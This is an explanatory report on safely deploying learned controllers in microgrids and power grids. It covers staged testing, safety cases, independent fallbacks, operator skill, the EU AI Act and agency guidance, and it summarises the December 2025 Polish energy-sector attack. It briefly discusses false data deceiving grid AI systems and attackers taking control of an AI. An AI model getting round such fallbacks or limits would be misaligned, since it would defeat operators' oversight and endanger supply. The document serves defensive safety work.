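Tests with real control hardware mostly reveal timing problems. Suppose the breaker at the 900 kW site opens after imports have exceeded the limit for ten seconds. The meter takes one second to report, the control program runs every five seconds, and sending and carrying out a command takes 1.5 seconds. In the worst case, the site cuts load after 7.5 seconds. If one message gets lost and the program repeats it on the next run, the cut comes after 12.5 seconds, when the breaker has already opened. Even rare crashes matter, because a program that runs every five seconds and crashes once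 in 3,000 runs, like the solver in the Belgian test, crashes almost six times a day.

In silent running, the learned controller receives live data and records its commands without sending them. Staff then compare these commands with what the existing system did. However, the existing system still determines the state of the equipment. If it keeps the battery above 60 per cent and the learned controller would often run it down to 20, staff can't see how the learned controller behaves at 20 per cent with live data. When the learned controller first acts live, staff can allow for this by keeping the battery above 50 per cent, then lowering that limit in steps.

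The advice stage tests the staff as well as the program. If they approve 98 per cent of recommendations, the advice may be good or they may have stopped checking it. Trainers can find out which by inserting wrong recommendations into simulator sessions. If staff reject 12 out of 20, they catch about 60 per cent of such errors, although with so few trials the true figure could be from 36 to 81 per cent. The advice stage produces little evidence about a tool if control-room staff hardly use it, as Swissgrid's experience shows.

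Once the controller is allowed to act, a separate fixed program has to enforce its limits. This program might let the controller change battery power by no more than 50 kW at a time, and only while staff are on duty. CISA also recommends setting thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. When the system changes, it should return to the earliest stage the change affects. A retrained model goes back to replay, a new import limit requires new simulations, and a replacement inverter requires new hardware tests.

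### A safety case for a microgrid controller

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Engineers already use safety cases in fields such as nuclear power and railways. Each safety case has a main claim supported by smaller claims.

For the 900 kW site, the main claim might be that the learned controller will cut off critical loads less than once in 100 years. The controller sets only the battery's power. Fixed programs handle the import limit, load shedding and reconnection.

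| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| The battery always holds the reserve for critical loads | Capacity test and simulated outages | Ageing since the last test |
| The fallback controller can take over from any state the learned controller may reach | Calculation of the safe set, checked on hardware | New equipment or settings |
| Imports never stay above the limit long enough to open the breaker | Timed tests with lost messages | A lower limit or a faulty meter |
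| Staff can run the site without the learned controller | Regular drills | Missed drills or new staff |

The designers also have to estimate the total risk. For each kind of event, they multiply how often it happens by the chance that it leads the controller to cut off a critical load. These figures are invented:

| Event | Times a year | Chance of cutting off critical loads | Expected cut-offs a year |
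|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection lost | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0005 |
| Battery charge reading freezes | 0.2 | 1 in 20 | 0.0100 |
| Controller crashes | 12 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0012 |
| Forecasts stop arriving | 20 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.0010 |

The total is 0.0127 a year, or once in about 79 years, so the main claim fails. Almost four fifths of the risk comes from the frozen reading, even though it is the rarest event in the table. If a second, independent measurement catches nine out of ten frozen readings, the total falls to 0.0037, or once in about 270 years. An extra sensor would have improved safety here much more than further training.

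A safety case lets a reviewer challenge one claim at a time. Its main weakness is that the people who write it usually want approval, and they can estimate only the risks they have thought of. A safety case for the Spanish grid would probably have assumed that plants would stay connected up to the voltage limits in the rules. The reviewer should therefore be independent of the project and look for events the safety case leaves out.

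Writing a safety case from scratch is a lot of work for a small utility. EPRI's *SAFERai.power* is an initiative to develop shared material, including templates for evidence from both the supplier of an AI system and the company that uses it. The material will also cover failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC, PJM, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the founding members. Shared templates would make systems easier to compare, but each site would still need its own tests.

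### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, describes the attack in detail. The attack is a good test of what equipment does when it loses contact with its operator, although it didn't involve a learned controller.

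Each farm connects to the grid through a normally unstaffed substation. A device there called a remote terminal unit (RTU) sends measurements to the distribution company and carries out its commands. The attackers entered through internet-facing firewalls that did not require multi-factor authentication, then used default passwords to reach the equipment behind the firewalls.

| Equipment | What the attackers did | Effect |
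|---|---|---|
| RTUs from Hitachi | Installed corrupted firmware | Endless restarts |
| RTUs from Mikronika | Deleted the files | Device failure |
| Serial converters, which link older equipment to the network | Reset them and changed their passwords and addresses | Unavailable and slower to restore |
| Local operator screens at some sites | Ran data-wiping software | Damaged data |
| Protection relays, in two cases | Deleted essential files | Relays shut down and couldn't restart |

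The distribution companies could no longer monitor the farms or control them remotely. The farms kept producing electricity because the RTUs handled remote control, and the turbines and solar inverters didn't need them to generate. Poland's transmission operator reported no effect on grid stability.

Good design was only part of the reason. According to CERT Polska, the attackers had enough access that they might have disrupted generation too. Analyses indicated that the grid would have remained stable that day even if it had lost all 30 farms. An attack on a much larger share of generation could have ended differently, as could a short circuit at a farm whose protection relay was out of service.

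A backup connection to the distribution company couldn't restore control once the RTU at its end had failed. The farms' internal networks often had separate sections, but the attackers had administrator rights on the firewall between them. The newest of the four RTU firmware versions could check that an update was genuine, but nobody had switched this check on, and a known flaw would have let an attacker bypass it anyway.

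Some separation did work. Where an operator screen had a different administrator password, the attackers failed to guess it and the screen survived. Distribution companies in Poland also typically require a simple serial link between their systems and each farm, which CERT Polska considers harder to use as a route into their networks.

Another attack that month reached a heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traces it to a private mobile data network set up to let any device on it contact any other. The attackers stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. The plant's staff responded quickly, so the outage was short and customers kept their heating.

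### Keeping the fallback independent

A fallback controller is much less useful if the same fault can disable both it and the learned controller. Suppose each fails in 1 per cent of emergencies. If their failures are independent, both fail together in 1 emergency out of 10,000. Reliability engineers use a simple model for shared causes, in which p is each controller's failure rate and β is the share of failures that affect both:

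P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is about 0.0011, nearly 11 times the rate for independent failures. If the shared cause is a stolen password that opens both systems, β is close to 1 for that attack, and the second controller adds almost no protection.

If the learned controller and the fallback use separate sensors for the few measurements that a handover depends on, one false reading can't mislead both. With two readings of the battery's charge, the site can at least detect when they disagree. The fallback should then use the lower reading when planning to discharge and the higher one when planning to charge, since it can't determine which is right.

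A battery's fallback has to work when the communications network is down. If the battery kept following a last command to discharge at 250 kW, it would use the 100 kWh above its reserve in 24 minutes and then start on the reserve. A local timer that switches to a safe setting after two minutes without a message would limit the discharge to about 8 kWh. The safe setting has to suit the site, because stopping the battery altogether would black out an island that depends on it for voltage and frequency.

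The learned controller and its fallback should run on separate hardware, with separate passwords and software updates. Otherwise, one bad update can stop both. They can still share a fault if their designers worked from the same wrong model of the equipment. This is a good reason to make the fallback as simple as possible, ideally a few rules that engineers can test completely.

This independence costs money, and every extra device needs maintenance and protection. A small site can't duplicate everything, so it should start with the items that contribute most to its estimated risk, such as the charge reading in the safety case. Saman Zonouz, a security researcher at Georgia Tech who is helping to plan a National Academies workshop on AI in the grid, similarly wants a grid that keeps operating safely when an AI system fails or an attacker takes control of it (Georgia Tech, *GT Cybersecurity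 Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI*, 2026). His laboratory has shown that false data can deceive AI systems, including those meant to protect a grid.

### When a person can intervene

The quick response at the Polish heat and power plant supports keeping trained people in charge, but people can help only if they have time. Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds to notice an alarm, 60 to work out the cause and 30 to choose and carry out a response, or 100 seconds in total. The Iberian grid collapsed 84 seconds after the voltage began its final rise, so an operator who started as soon as the rise began would have finished 16 seconds too late. An overloaded line that takes 15 minutes to disconnect leaves plenty of time for the same steps.

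Data centres switch to backup power within milliseconds, so a person can't approve each transfer. Engineers have to oversee transfers beforehand, by choosing the thresholds and testing the equipment, and afterwards, by examining the records. CISA recommends logging an AI system's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish its commands from those of staff and other machines.

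CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before an operator notices them. For fast decisions, these two points suggest that operators should either use fixed logic or limit the learned controller so tightly that its worst command is tolerable, because a person with half a second to approve a command adds delay but little safety.

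Even when operators have enough time to take over, they can lose the skill to do so. Suppose a control room with eight operators used to take manual control 200 times a year, and a learned controller cuts that to four. Each operator then goes from 25 takeovers a year to one every two years, on average. The remaining takeovers will also tend to be the hardest, because the controller handles the routine cases.

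CISA lists this loss of manual skill among the risks of AI, and recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or machine vibration. It expects human involvement in decisions to help maintain skills, but merely approving recommendations is likely to help only partly, because judging a finished plan is different from making one under pressure. Monthly simulator drills would give each operator 12 practice takeovers a year. Occasionally running the real site by hand during a quiet shift would also test whether the manual controls still work.

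### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended for use as a safety component in the supply of electricity. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. This definition could cover a learned controller whose mistakes cause blackouts.

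However, the Act's preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function. On that reading, a program that monitors a grid for danger could be high-risk, while the learned controller that runs the grid might not be, because the grid can't function without it. That would be strange, because the controller can do more damage. A careful supplier would assume that both are high-risk.

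The Act also exempts some systems in the listed fields if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A program that sorts maintenance reports might qualify, but a controller that sets the power of a large battery probably wouldn't.

High-risk systems have to meet several requirements that bear directly on learned controllers:

- Risk management has to continue throughout the system's life. Suppliers must test it against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance, so they can't pick a convenient pass mark after seeing the results.
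- Human overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it in a safe state. They also have to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.
- The system must be robust against errors, faults and attacks. The Act names backup plans as one way to achieve this. Systems that keep learning in service need safeguards against biased outputs feeding back into later training.

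Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and must keep the automatic logs for at least six months. If an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, a report is due within two days.

The stop requirement needs care on a grid, because switching off the controller of an islanded microgrid could cause the blackout that the overseer wanted to prevent. A safe stop therefore means handing over to a fallback controller, and the supplier has to show that the handover works from any state in which someone might press the stop button.

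The Act sets no acceptable failure rate for a grid controller. For electricity systems, it lets suppliers assess their own compliance without an outside body. The written evidence is therefore very important, because a regulator may not examine it closely until after an incident.

An amending law moved the start date of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as electricity supply. A system already on the market by then generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, which gives suppliers a reason to launch early. In the meantime, grid companies must follow the EU's operating rules, including the N-1 requirement, which applies whether a person, an optimiser or a neural network chose the settings.

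### Advice from agencies and regulators

CISA's guidance is voluntary and has no legal force, but it is the most detailed of the official texts on AI in control systems. Its clearest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. CISA expects predictive models to work close to the equipment and language models to work mostly in business systems, using data exported from the control network.

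Much of CISA's advice concerns suppliers. The agency wants operators to ask where AI is embedded in a product, where the model runs and whether the product works without a constant internet connection. Operators should be able to switch the AI features off. Data should flow out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent way in. This suits forecasting and maintenance, but a learned controller has to send commands back, so that return path needs its own safety layer and strict limits.

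The guidance gives no numerical test of when a controller is ready. Its worked example is a program that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets that include a 25 per cent cut in downtime. The main risk listed for that program is replacing equipment too early, so the example offers little help with a controller that could overload a line within minutes. CISA acknowledges that current AI standards mainly suit office systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

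In North America, NERC's mandatory standards apply whatever software a control room uses. They require certified staff in real-time operating positions and an assessment of the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes. NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but it creates no new duties. In Britain, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector*, published by the energy regulator Ofgem in 2025, covers governance, risk and staff skills. It is also voluntary, but companies remain bound by their licences and by existing safety and security law.

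Researchers have proposed more detailed frameworks, such as AAIGF-E, published in 2026, which contains 111 controls in seven phases. A long checklist can stop a team from forgetting a step, but the number of controls completed is a poor measure of safety, because a project could complete 110 of the 111 and still lack a working fallback.

Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A-CPES*, propose a framework for AI agents that would decide which problem a grid's optimisation program should solve, then turn the solution into switching orders. They want rules on authorisation and accountability for this entire loop to be in place before the agent starts work. They also describe eight ways such a system could fail, each phrased as a prediction that tests could disprove. This format is useful because an operator can turn each prediction into a simulated fault.

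### New York's inventory of AI systems

Regulators can't check these safeguards unless they know which AI systems utilities are using. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI within 60 days. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year.

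The order is binding, but it requires disclosure rather than a safety test. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, utilities must also submit their AI policies, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. Its concerns include invented output, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The commission plans to use the replies to decide what further rules are needed.

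The uses reported so far are mostly tasks far from direct control, such as predicting outages, analysing drone images of vegetation and answering customers. The commission's definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the inventory would include both a demand forecast and a battery controller. It will be much more useful if utilities also state which systems can send commands to equipment, what limits apply and what takes over when one fails.

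In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator to review how utility companies use AI, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). They want details of each AI system, the level of human oversight, the rules for its use and the outside suppliers involved.
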